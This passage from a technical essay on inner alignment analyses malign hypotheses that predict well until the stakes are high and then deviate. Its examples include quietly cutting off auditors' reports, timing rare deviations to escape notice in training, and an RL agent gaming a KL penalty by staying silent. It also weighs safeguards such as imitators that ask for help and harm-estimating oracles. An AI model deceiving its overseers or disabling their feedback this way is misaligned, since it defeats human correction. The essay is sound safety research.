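If the true hypothesis is missing, the best honest one is only an approximation, and a malign hypothesis might approximate the world better. It would then gain weight between deviations. This literature has no theorem that quantifies the effect, but the odds formula suggests how bad it could be. Suppose the malign hypothesis predicts better than every honest one by an average of 0.001 bits per step, an advantage too small to notice on any single prediction. After a million steps it has gained 1,000 bits, enough for 500 deviations at 2 bits each.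 It can make another deviation every 2,000 steps for as long as the system runs, so the total number has no fixed limit.

*MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* notes earlier work showing that both Bayesian and MAP-style learning "may fail very badly" when the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem in principle by including every computable hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says this means there is always an expert that performs well. But nobody can compute the mixture of all these hypotheses, and any learner that runs on a real computer must omit most of them.

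A malign hypothesis might get its advantage by reasoning better than the learner's designers did. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a participant describes one that replaces the designers' crude prior with a better one and so works out the facts sooner. An honest hypothesis that reasoned equally well would cancel the advantage, because it would gain weight just as fast and never lose any through deliberate errors. So the danger depends on whether the learner can find a hypothesis that predicts as well but has no bad intentions. Of the three ways a malign hypothesis could gain room for more errors, this one looks the most serious, because more checking doesn't fix it and longer training makes it worse.

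### Which decisions would it pick?

Suppose the company's learner vets a million payments, of which five are for £1 million each and the rest are for £1. If it makes five errors at random, the expected loss is about £30. If a malign hypothesis makes the five errors on the largest payments, the loss is £5 million. If every payment is for £1, five errors lose £5 however they are chosen.

A participant in the same discussion assumes that each malign hypothesis deviates only once. Another adds that if N is the largest number of steps anyone could feasibly train for, a competent malign hypothesis would deviate with a probability below 1/N, and probably far below it, so the engineers would be unlikely to see a deviation in training. The hypothesis would weigh how much it could achieve by deviating at a given moment against the chance that somebody would step in.

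Formal limits on a learner's losses don't rule this out. Hutter turns the limit on prediction error into a limit on total loss for a learner whose decisions can each cause a loss. If perfect predictions would lead to no loss, the learner's expected total loss is at most 2 ln(1/w) times the largest loss that a single step can cause. With w = 2⁻²⁰, that is about 28 times the largest loss. If one payment could bankrupt the company, the limit is about 28 times the loss from a bankruptcy, which is too high to rule one out.

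Part of Christiano's case for building systems that survive badly timed errors applies even without an adversary. He thinks a design that fails under such errors usually has a weakness that nobody has spotted yet, and he illustrates this with one of his own proposals.

The proposal was a way to train an AI on questions too large to check directly. Suppose somebody asks it whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check its answer, they ask the same question about the numbers from 1 to 4,000 and from 4,001 to 8,000, and reward the AI if the three answers fit together. Then they pick one half and split it again. After about 13 splits they reach a claim about a single number, which they check by hand. If the AI makes no mistake at any stage, every answer must be right.

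Now suppose the AI's only mistake is believing that 1 is prime. Its count is one too high for every range that includes 1, so its answer about the whole range is wrong, but its answers are all consistent with each other. Only a check on the number 1 itself could reveal the mistake, and the random splits end there once in 8,000 tries. The AI would give the wrong answer about 8,000 times, on average, before it received any useful feedback, so a guarantee of "at most one error" is worth very little here. Christiano concluded that such a system needs a way to focus on the cases most likely to surprise it.

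In the post's two outlandish scenarios, the errors might really be timed adversarially. One involves an AI that reasons like a Bayesian and takes seriously the idea that it is in a computer simulation. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary view of the world until the simulation ends or its makers change the rules, so almost no evidence bears on it before then. If it starts out nearly as likely as the ordinary view, it stays that way indefinitely. An AI that expects the simulation to end in a few minutes might do something very strange without any hostile intent.

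If the minutes pass and nothing happens, the AI learns from its mistake. Suppose the simulation hypothesis starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favor and gives each day a 1/2 chance of being the last. Every ordinary day halves the odds, so after ten days the two hypotheses are equally likely. The AI might therefore behave strangely for a week or two before settling down.

The other scenario is the evolved model described earlier, which performs well only until the stakes are high. Christiano observes that each time it then pursues its own ends, it falls behind an honest competitor, provided that the selection process had found one and is still running. He allows that this could fail, for example if training gets stuck on a mediocre solution. More generally, he argues that a strange situation can produce only a limited amount of strange behaviour, so a system that tolerates a little of it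 can wait for things to settle down.

### When one deviation is enough

Suppose one of the requests the company's learner has to vet is to change the address where the auditors send their reports, rather than to make a payment. The true hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.8 to the auditors objecting, and the malign one assigns 0.2. The malign hypothesis still has odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favor, so the company approves the request, and the reports stop arriving.

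The odds formula updates only on reported outcomes, so once the reports stop, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 permanently. The malign hypothesis had been limited to five deviations, each losing it 2 bits, but unreported deviations lose it nothing, so it can approve every fraudulent payment that follows. An error counts only when feedback reveals it, so none of these approvals count as errors by the learner.

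This outcome doesn't contradict any theorem, because Hutter assumes that the learner's actions don't influence the environment. In his example, someone uses a weather forecast to choose between sunglasses and an umbrella, and neither choice affects tomorrow's weather. But the company's learner made a decision that changed what it would observe afterwards. Christiano's reassurance is also conditional: he promises only that a system can survive some strange behaviour if it is built to withstand it. A system that lets one decision cut off its own feedback doesn't meet that condition.

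A malign hypothesis can do serious harm even if the feedback continues. If the learner approves a single payment that empties the company's accounts, the auditors can report the fraud the next morning and the hypothesis will lose its weight as the formula requires, but the money will already be gone. So it hardly matters that a deterministic hypothesis gets only one deviation.

In a high-stakes setting, a smaller budget offers little protection unless it is too small for even one deviation. If a designer improves the prior and cuts the malign hypothesis's head start from 10 bits to 4, the hypothesis can make two deviations instead of five, but the company still goes bankrupt on the first. The learner's two hypotheses did disagree, 0.2 against 0.8, before the company approved anything, and that disagreement could have served as a warning. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter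 and Nanda, 2022) proposes a learner that asks a human when its hypotheses disagree in this way.

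## Can a learner ask for help before a malign hypothesis acts?

Cohen and colleagues propose a learner that tries to imitate what a human, called the demonstrator, would do in its place. The learner can also make a query, which lets the demonstrator decide instead.

Suppose the payments company trains such an imitator on an experienced clerk. The hypotheses are now models of the clerk, and each one gives a probability that she will approve or block a particular request.

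### How the imitator chooses between acting and asking

For each request, the imitator goes through four steps:

1. It updates the weight of every model by Bayes' rule, using only the decisions that the clerk made herself. Its own decisions say nothing about her.
2. It ranks the models by weight and selects a top set. A model gets in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a small number. A smaller α lets in more models, though never more than 1/α.
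3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, it queries the clerk.

Suppose the top set contains only the true model of the clerk and a malign one, which again has odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour.

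| Request | Clerk approves, by the true model | Clerk approves, by the malign model | Imitator approves | Imitator blocks | Imitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Unusual invoice | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New address for the auditors' reports | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A Bayesian mixture would approve the new address with a probability of about 0.9, because the malign model has nearly all the weight. The imitator never approves it unaided, because one model in the top set gives approval a probability of zero. It will probably ask the clerk, who blocks the request. Her answer is also evidence against the malign model, which gave it a probability of only 0.1, so that model's odds fall to about 102 to 1. The malign model has used part of its deviation budget without getting the address approved.

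The weights still determine which models get into the top set. At odds of 1,024 to 1, the true model has slightly less than a thousandth of the total weight, so it gets in if α is 0.0005 but not if α is 0.01. With α at 0.01, the imitator would consult only the malign model and approve the new address nine times out of ten.

### What the theorems promise

Cohen and his colleagues prove five main results. The first limits how much the imitator asks. Let θ be the probability of a query on a given step, |A| the number of possible actions, and w the prior weight of the true model. Then, over an unlimited number of steps:

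```
expected sum of θ³ ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)
```

The imitator can keep asking for help forever, but its queries must become rarer. For example, θ could fall as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. The sum of θ³ over all steps would then be about 2.6, even though the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and more after that.

The proof starts from a weighted average of the few best models. The predictions of this average approach the truth, and they still do if the lowest-ranked model is dropped. The dropped model must therefore predict nearly the same things, because α ensures that it had a reasonable share of the weight. So all the models in the top set come to agree. This argument bounds the squared disagreement on the steps where the imitator sees the clerk's decision. It sees her decision only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, and this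 extra factor turns the square into a cube.

The second theorem is that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, the chance that the true model ever leaves the set is at most 1%.

The other three theorems cover only the runs in which the true model stays in. On those runs, the imitator is never more likely to take an action unaided than the clerk is to take it. Its probabilities fall short of hers by exactly θ in total, so its behaviour approaches hers as queries become rarer. The third theorem limits the sum of the cubed shortfalls to the first theorem's limit divided by 1 − α/w.

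The fourth compares whole courses of events. It considers everything that happens over t steps under the imitator, and everything that would have happened if the clerk had made every decision. The KL divergence between the two is at most:

```
α⁻¹ |A|^(1/3) (24/w + 12)^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)²  −  log(1 − α/w)
```

This grows as t^(2/3), so the divergence per step shrinks towards zero. The divergence is measured from the imitator to the clerk, so the clerk may bring about things that the imitator never would, but not the reverse.

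### Do unlikely disasters stay unlikely?

The fifth theorem is the one that Cohen and his colleagues call their main result. Take some bad course of events over t steps that would have had probability p if the clerk had made every decision. Write s for the right-hand side of the first theorem. The probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true model in the top set throughout, is at most:

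```
t² s / [ log(t² s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + (t² s)^(1/3) / (3 p^(1/3))) ]³
```

This limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly, only as fast as a power of the logarithm of p. Suppose, generously, that there are two actions, the true model starts with half of all the weight, α is 0.005, and the imitator makes only 100 decisions. The limit then drops below 100% only when p is below about 10⁻⁹²³⁰, and nobody could establish that a clerk's chance of doing anything is that low.

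The limit is so weak because small excesses multiply over many steps. On any one step, the total probability of an action, including the times when the clerk takes it after a query, is at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the clerk alone. The limit on queries also holds only on average, so the proof has to allow for a disaster that coincides with an unusually long run of queries.

The same factor gives a much better guarantee when a single decision does the damage. The imitator approves the unusual invoice unaided with probability 0.2. It asks the clerk with probability 0.6, and she then approves a fifth of the time, which brings the total probability of approval to 0.32. The clerk alone would approve the invoice with probability 0.2, and the imitator's total can never be more than double hers. Suppose the clerk's chance of approving a ruinous payment is at most one in a million, whatever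 has happened beforehand. Over 1,000 payments, the imitator's chance of letting one through is then at most about 2 in 1,000, or zero if the clerk would never approve one.

This seems more useful than the fifth theorem in a high-stakes setting. It still leaves a chance of up to α/w that the true model drops out of the top set. To make that chance 1,000 times smaller, the designers have to make α 1,000 times smaller, which raises the limit in the first theorem by a factor of a billion.

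### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and his colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator specifies four features, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Since each of these twelve probabilities can take three values, there are 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. A client leaves if some other set of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own, so a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation without one.

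With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 487 queries, give or take 53, in runs of 32,768 steps. No client left during any of the 20 runs. Clients make requests on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of the requests.

Even an unlikely model can make the imitator cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the best-supported model gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22. Another model, with only about one four-millionth of the weight, gave it 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11.

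The first theorem is far too loose to predict what happened in this experiment, for which its right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem limits a sum of cubed probabilities over an unlimited run, while the 487 is a count of queries over a finite one. But the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability itself, so the cubes in these runs can't have added up to more than about 487 on average.

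The experiment is encouraging about how much help the imitator needs with an ordinary task. It doesn't test the imitator against malign hypotheses, because every model in it has fixed preferences and so couldn't behave well for 30,000 steps and then deviate.

### What the guarantees assume

The theorems require realizability, meaning that one of the models has to match the clerk exactly. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* argues that this is easier for a model of a person than for a model of the world, because the imitator can be bigger than the person, but concedes that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings. The paper suggests that a close approximation might be good enough but doesn't prove it. A malign model that predicts the clerk better than any honest approximation could push all the honest ones out of the top set.

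The designers also have to guess w, because α must be well below it. Cohen and his colleagues can't offer general guidance on how to make that guess. If it is too high, the true model may drop out, and if it is too low, the imitator asks for help more often than it needs to. Letting the clerk make the first few thousand decisions herself may help. If many models get some of those decisions wrong, the true one will have much more weight when the imitator starts work.

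The last two theorems need what the paper calls fairness, which means that an action has the same consequences whoever takes it. Fraudsters would break this assumption if they could tell when the clerk was on duty and sent their forged invoices only when she wasn't.

The learner also needs a safe way to wait for a human. A company can usually hold a payment overnight, but a car in fast traffic can't stop in its lane until somebody answers. In the discussion of the imitator, one participant worried that many AI systems could meet the same unfamiliar situation and all stop at once. That might bring down an electricity grid, even if each system was right to ask for help.

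### Could a learner judge the harm instead?

An imitator can only be as good as its demonstrator, but *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that would work on any AI agent. Before the agent acts, a separate system estimates the probability of harm under each plausible theory of the world. It rejects the action if the highest of these estimates is above a threshold.

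They compare this to a committee whose members have theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that member's.

Real theories don't all fit equally well, so Bengio and his colleagues use the same top set as the imitator. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate in the top set for any action at any step. Suppose the auditors' new address has an 80% chance of causing harm under the true theory, but only 1% under a malign theory favored over it by 1,024 to 1. The weighted average is about 1%, which the company might accept, but the highest estimate is 80%.

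The method can also help with missing reports. One theory might predict when fraud happens, and another might predict when the auditors record it. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of data favours the one the company cares about. But if the company counts tampering with the records as a harm in itself, the system can try to prevent the first case of tampering.

The drawback is that the check can reject a harmless action because a single theory predicts harm. Bengio and his colleagues tested the check on an agent that repeatedly pulls one of ten levers. Each lever gives a random reward and explodes if the reward exceeds a set level. When α was close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. When α was close to 1, the check rejected almost nothing, and the agent soon died in an explosion. At intermediate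 values of α, the check worked about as well as averaging the theories.

The agent started with 1,024 equally weighted candidates for the truth, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001. The check interferes with the agent most at such small values. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the check never underestimates the risk, but it doesn't limit how much the check may overestimate it. Bengio and his colleagues list this overestimation as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

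### Why isn't it enough to stay close to an imitator?

Developers usually want a language model to do more than imitate people. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that score well. During RL, they use a KL divergence penalty to discourage the model from drifting away from the base model. They hope that a model that stays close to an imitation of humans won't do anything a human would never do.

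*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail. A base model trained on human data learns to expect what humans do, but it can still give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose the clerk would never approve a new address for the auditors' reports, but a base model trained on her decisions gives approval a probability of 5%, because no such request has come up before. An RL agent that always approves the request incurs a penalty of only log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, whereas the penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the clerk's own behavior.

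Their main theorem uses hypotheses that work like Switch. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers all computable models, so for every model of the clerk it includes a twin that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and then predicts the actions that get the highest possible reward. If describing the event and the reward-seeking takes 20 extra bits of program, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight. As with Steady and Switch, training doesn't change this ratio. When the event happens, the RL agent can copy the twin for a total penalty of about 20 bits, however long it continues.

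More data helps only by including simple events that had never happened before, and there are always more of these events to come. Cohen, Bengio and their colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

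Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model. An RL agent played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral was the base model and wrote the student's lines. The agent could diverge from the base model by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats.

With the larger allowance, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring system treated this as neutral, which was less risky than conversation. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none of the allowance. With the smaller allowance, the agent did the same thing less consistently. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who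 behaves like this. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the unmodified base model above the agent with the smaller allowance 85% of the time.

The experiment shows that an agent can incur most of its divergence when it first leaves human-like behaviour, then add little by staying away. One practical lesson is that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per word. The experiment doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the theoretical argument depends on, and the outcome it produced, a silent teacher, is not a catastrophe.

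The proposed remedy is to replace the base model with the imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model is in the top set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would, so any penalty measured against the imitator is at least as large as the penalty measured against the human. In the new-address example, the imitator gives approval a probability of zero, so the RL agent can't approve, whatever the reward.

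Sometimes the restriction will rule out every available action, and the agent then has to ask a human. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model. The restriction might also hold back an agent that could otherwise do far better than people. Cohen, Bengio and their colleagues claim only that their approach could reach "decently-superhuman performance".

### Other ways to decide when to ask

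A learner can also decide when to ask for help without weighing hypotheses. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider a learner facing two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. It can't find out which is which without risking low reward for ever, so it needs outside help. Their learner asks a mentor when its situation is too far from those it already knows, by a distance measure that the designers supply. Even when some mistakes are irreversible, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks both go to zero.

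The designers no longer have to guess w, but they need a good measure of distance. A forged invoice may differ from a real one by a single digit in the account number, but the measure has to treat the two as far apart. The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations gain dimensions. With n dimensions, the limit on regret over T decisions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the limit is about 32,000 for a million decisions in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten.

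*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to Bayesian learning and uses hypotheses like Switch to make an agent careful. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also includes worlds where the reward falls to −L, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new. When something unprecedented happens, it can't rule out worlds that match its experience so far but turn terrible from then on. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over until it recovers. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

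Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent will never bring about a given simple event before a mentor has. But the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may pass up discoveries that no mentor could make. It might also build a successor that lacks these restraints, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop the successor. No computer can run the exact form of the agent.

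The expected number of times that caution makes the agent hand over is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where γ is the factor by which it discounts each later reward. This limit grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, more slowly than the imitator's limit, but L has to double for every extra bit needed to describe the event. For an event that takes 20 bits, L is at least about a million, even if we ignore a constant in the theorem that could make it much larger. With L at that minimum, γ at 0.99 and w at 2⁻²⁰, the limit is about 1.5 billion handovers.

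## How often would the learner have to ask?

A learner that hands every decision to a human is as safe as the human, but it saves no work. The travel agency's imitator rarely had to ask, but none of its models was malign. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case where bad models make a learner ask far more often.

### A case where the learner has to ask every time

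Suppose the payments company's imitator has N equally weighted models of the clerk, one true and the rest bad. The imitator faces N requests, and a wrong decision on any of them could ruin the company. On one request, which the imitator can't identify in advance, all the bad models recommend the same ruinous action. On each of the other N − 1 requests, all but one of the bad models agree with the true model, and the exception labels the right action ruinous. A different bad model is the exception each time.

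With four models, of which C is the true one, the requests might go like this:

| Request | Objection | Clerk's decision | Models eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A says block | approve | A |
| 2 | B says block | approve | B |
| 3 | C says block | block | D |
| 4 | none | no query needed | none |

On each of the first three requests, one model's output conflicts with what the rest recommend. The outlier is wrong on the first two, but on the third it is the true model, and ignoring it would ruin the company. The imitator can't tell these cases apart without asking.

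Christiano concluded that the learner has to query on all N decisions. Cohen accepted the conclusion but replied that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, because earlier answers eliminate some of the bad models. The exact maximum is N − 1 queries, and the average is about N/2 if the ruinous request is equally likely to come at any point. Both figures grow in proportion to N, which is 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. A majority vote would make at most one mistake on the whole sequence, which is excellent if only the total counts, but here that mistake could be the ruinous payment.

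The limit on a Bayesian mixture's errors grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight, but Christiano saw no way to get a logarithmic limit on the learner's queries. He suspected that a true model of a person has a prior weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, in which case no human could answer 1/w questions. The limit that Cohen and colleagues proved is even larger, growing at least as fast as 1/w⁴ because α has to be well below w.

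Other kinds of learner face the same difficulty. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, any algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. They measure success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks compound. A 99% chance of surviving each of 100 rounds leaves only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

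They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. Their algorithm's regret and query rate then both approach zero as runs get longer. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that an algorithm with this kind of guarantee against catastrophe also earns high reward, without any modification. Christiano hoped that something similar would work in the Bayesian case, because the bad models in his example are rather weird and there might not be many like them.

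### Kosoy's rule for when to ask

Ordinary observations would eliminate the models that were merely mistaken, leaving the true model of the clerk and the malign models, all of which can predict her correctly. Cohen argued that the true model's share of the remaining weight would then depend on its prior weight relative to theirs, not on the absolute size of its prior weight.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy turned this idea into a rule. For simplicity, she assumed that there are only two possible actions, 0 and 1, that every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty, and that the predictor outputs whichever action is more probable. She also made four assumptions about safety:

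- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, a known number. The learner discards every hypothesis with less than that.
- All the malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε, also known.
- A predictor that uses any part of the prior with no malign hypotheses in it is safe.
- Querying the human instead of acting never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

On each decision, the learner adds up the prior weights of the hypotheses that no evidence has yet contradicted:

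```
p₀ = total weight of surviving hypotheses that predict 0
p₁ = total weight of surviving hypotheses that predict 1

If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or p₁ = 0:   output 0
If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or p₀ = 0:   output 1
Otherwise:                   query the human
```

The learner acts only if one answer leads by more than ε or all the surviving hypotheses agree. Cohen explained that acting on such a lead is safe because malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, so removing them all could not overturn it. The learner therefore gives the same answer as a predictor free of malign hypotheses would have given. Acting when all the surviving hypotheses agree is also safe, because the true hypothesis is one of them.

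The limit on queries comes in two parts:

1. The learner queries only when the two sides are within ε of each other, so the human's answer eliminates roughly half of the surviving weight. Starting from a total of one, this can happen about log₂(1/ε) times before the surviving weight is down to about ε.
2. From then on, each query still eliminates at least one hypothesis. Every hypothesis weighs at least δ, so only about ε/δ of them can be left.

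The total is O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ). Ignoring constant factors, it works out as follows:

| Malign weight (ε) | True weight (δ) | Queries from halving | Malign-to-true ratio (ε/δ) | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | 1 | about 20 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | 20 | 1,024 | about 1,000 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ | 20 | 2¹⁰⁰ | about 10³⁰ |
| 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰¹⁰ | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | about 1 million |

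A clerk could answer 1,000 queries in a week or two. At one a second, 10³⁰ queries would take her trillions of times the age of the universe. Under Kosoy's rule, shown in the last row, a million queries are enough even though the true hypothesis is extremely improbable, because the malign hypotheses are almost as improbable.

The same formula applies to Christiano's hard case, in which N − 1 of N equally weighted hypotheses are malign. Here ε/δ is N − 1, and the rule makes the learner query whenever any hypothesis disagrees with the others.

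Kosoy's third assumption replaced an earlier one that she had decided was cheating. She had first assumed that it is safe to follow any harmless hypothesis at any given time, but a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, one harmless model of the clerk might pay suppliers in advance and then chase late deliveries, while another pays on delivery and never needs to chase. A learner that switched between them could pay in advance and never chase. Kosoy found the new assumption plausible but also wanted a formal justification for it. She pointed out that "the human does this" and "the AI does this" are physically different events, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

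Christiano agreed that her sketch settles how many queries a Bayesian learner needs if the human is deterministic. For a human who sometimes decides at random, he expected the number to grow as (ε/δ)², because malign hypotheses could then make many small shifts in probability. If ε/δ were 1,024, the learner would need about a million queries instead of 1,000. Cohen was a little wary of assuming that the argument carries over to this case. If a quantity is always 0 or 1 and tends to 0, it eventually stays at 0, so its sum is finite. But probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do.

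The number of queries also depends on how closely the learner has to match the human. Christiano thought keeping the risk of catastrophe within 1% of the human's own would take at least about 100 queries, and within 0.1% at least 1,000. Cohen doubted that anyone could do better. He believed his approach could achieve guarantees this tight but had not proved it. His closest result allowed the risk to be larger by a constant factor of around 40, and by more if the true model's prior weight was low. He was 75% confident that the weakness was in his proof and not in the algorithm.

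### How large is the malign-to-true ratio?

With Kosoy's formula, the problem becomes how large ε/δ is, and Christiano assigned significant probability to its being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to specify, he wouldn't be surprised if an honest one took 100 bits more than a malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. He would be more surprised if the two lengths were much closer than that, unless a model's skills separate very cleanly from its values.

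Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter. A malign model has to work out the truth and also decide when and how to deceive. The part that works out the truth, run as a separate model, should therefore be simpler than the whole.

Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A table of the first million prime numbers is long, but a program that calculates the table and then uses it can be short. In the same way, a short program might run a process that outputs a detailed model of the clerk, and then run that model. The model on its own would take longer to write down. Cohen could answer that whatever reasoning a malign model uses to compress the clerk should also be available to an honest one. Christiano saw this as the hard part of the whole problem. If Cohen's answer were true, nobody would need queries, because engineers could use the simplest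 model that fits.

Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong. Christiano thought it was clearly wrong for idealised learners, since agents evolving in a simple universe could take over a simple program's output, and probably wrong for smaller models too. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) also dismisses an argument much like Cohen's, that a learned model with goals of its own must be more complex than one without goals because it needs a world model plus something extra. The post calls this "exactly wrong", because nobody knows how to prove any such minimum complexity. That seems a fair criticism of Cohen's argument as a proof, but it doesn't show that malign models are simpler.

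In a separate exchange with Christiano, Cohen put numbers on the idealised case, in which agents in a simulated universe try to influence somebody else's predictions. Both sides of his comparison contain some way of picking out the data that important decisions depend on, since those are the predictions worth corrupting. The agents can do this by reasoning. An honest program can have the same instruction written into it directly. Cohen estimated how many bits each would take, and gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing his estimate after another hour's thought:

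| What has to be specified | Best guess (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge in the simulated universe | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program's output hasn't begun before they are ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly which output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to output the data behind important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the malign program** | **96** | |
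| Honest program that looks for the same data directly | 30 | 18–100 |

The honest program is 66 bits shorter, so it would have about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as much weight. The 5 bits for deceiving mean that only one in 32 of the civilisations that manipulate their output would do so to deceive. Cohen thought the others would output the correct bits because they believed their simulation would stop if they didn't.

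Christiano objected that this comparison gives the honest program an unfair advantage, because the honest program can search many possible worlds for important decisions, while the malign one has to start from a particular universe and run until agents evolve there. A fairer comparison would let the malign program search many worlds too, looking for some pattern that agents had deliberately created for it to find. Christiano thought it extremely likely that some such pattern is easier to specify than "an important decision". He also noted that the 15 and 5 bits together imply that only about one civilisation in a million attempts the deception, which he found surprisingly low but not totally indefensible.

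Cohen accepted that a search would save the malign program a significant number of bits. He had already lowered his estimate for guessing the right output from 40 bits to 25, which cuts the honest program's lead to 51. But he pointed out that the malign program would still have to combine signals from many places, or choose between them, and turn them into a sequence of bits. He tentatively thought the two kinds of search differ in length by at most 8 to 15 bits.

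A difference that small could reverse the result. Suppose the search for deliberate signals takes 15 bits fewer than the honest program's 30, and the agents need only the 5 bits for deciding to deceive. The malign program then takes 20 bits, 10 fewer than the honest one, so the ratio is about 1,000. The honest program's lead of 66 bits came largely from the choice of rival. Every bit doubles or halves the ratio, and Cohen's range for a single step spans 132 bits, so these estimates can't establish that a learner would need few queries. They do show that the ratio could be small, though Christiano's example of 100 extra bits might suggest otherwise.

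Cohen thought there might be fewer queries than the ratio suggests, because it measures the models' total weight rather than their number. A single malign model with 1,000 times the weight of the true one can be stopped with one query. Christiano answered that if a malign model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, adding up to 100 bits to its program produces about 2¹⁰⁰ variants. Cohen granted this, but if the added bits do nothing, every variant deviates at the same moment and one query eliminates them all. The variants would cause more queries only if the extra bits changed when the model deviates.

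### Could a different prior reduce the ratio?

Kosoy at first resisted the idea that the ratio could be huge. She argued that if the laws of physics are much easier to specify as part of a malign simulation, then people are overwhelmingly likely to be living in one. They would then have a bigger problem than AI risk, because whoever runs the simulation would probably turn it off once the attack was over.

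Christiano replied that Kosoy's argument assumes a very close match between the prior engineers write down and what they believe. The simplest program that predicts well on a given computer may save computation by identifying which parts of reality matter and modeling only those. It can predict well even if the rest of reality exists. Kosoy later marked her argument as wrong.

She had meanwhile accepted one reason why the ratio might be large. A hypothesis about the world needs laws of physics, but it also needs "bridge rules", which say where in that world the learner's observations come from. A malign simulation can explain why the learner finds itself exactly where an attack would pay off, so it needs far fewer bits for its bridge rules. Kosoy proposed a prior that removes this advantage:

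1. Choose a hypothesis about physics from the Solomonoff prior.
2. Choose a number n from a distribution that makes very large values likely.
3. Build a random machine with n internal states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.
4. Pass the output of the physics through this machine to get the learner's observations.

The physics still has to be simple to describe, but the bridge rules only have to be easy to compute. Every hypothesis can use long bridge rules without penalty, up to a generous limit, so a malign simulation gains little by shortening them.

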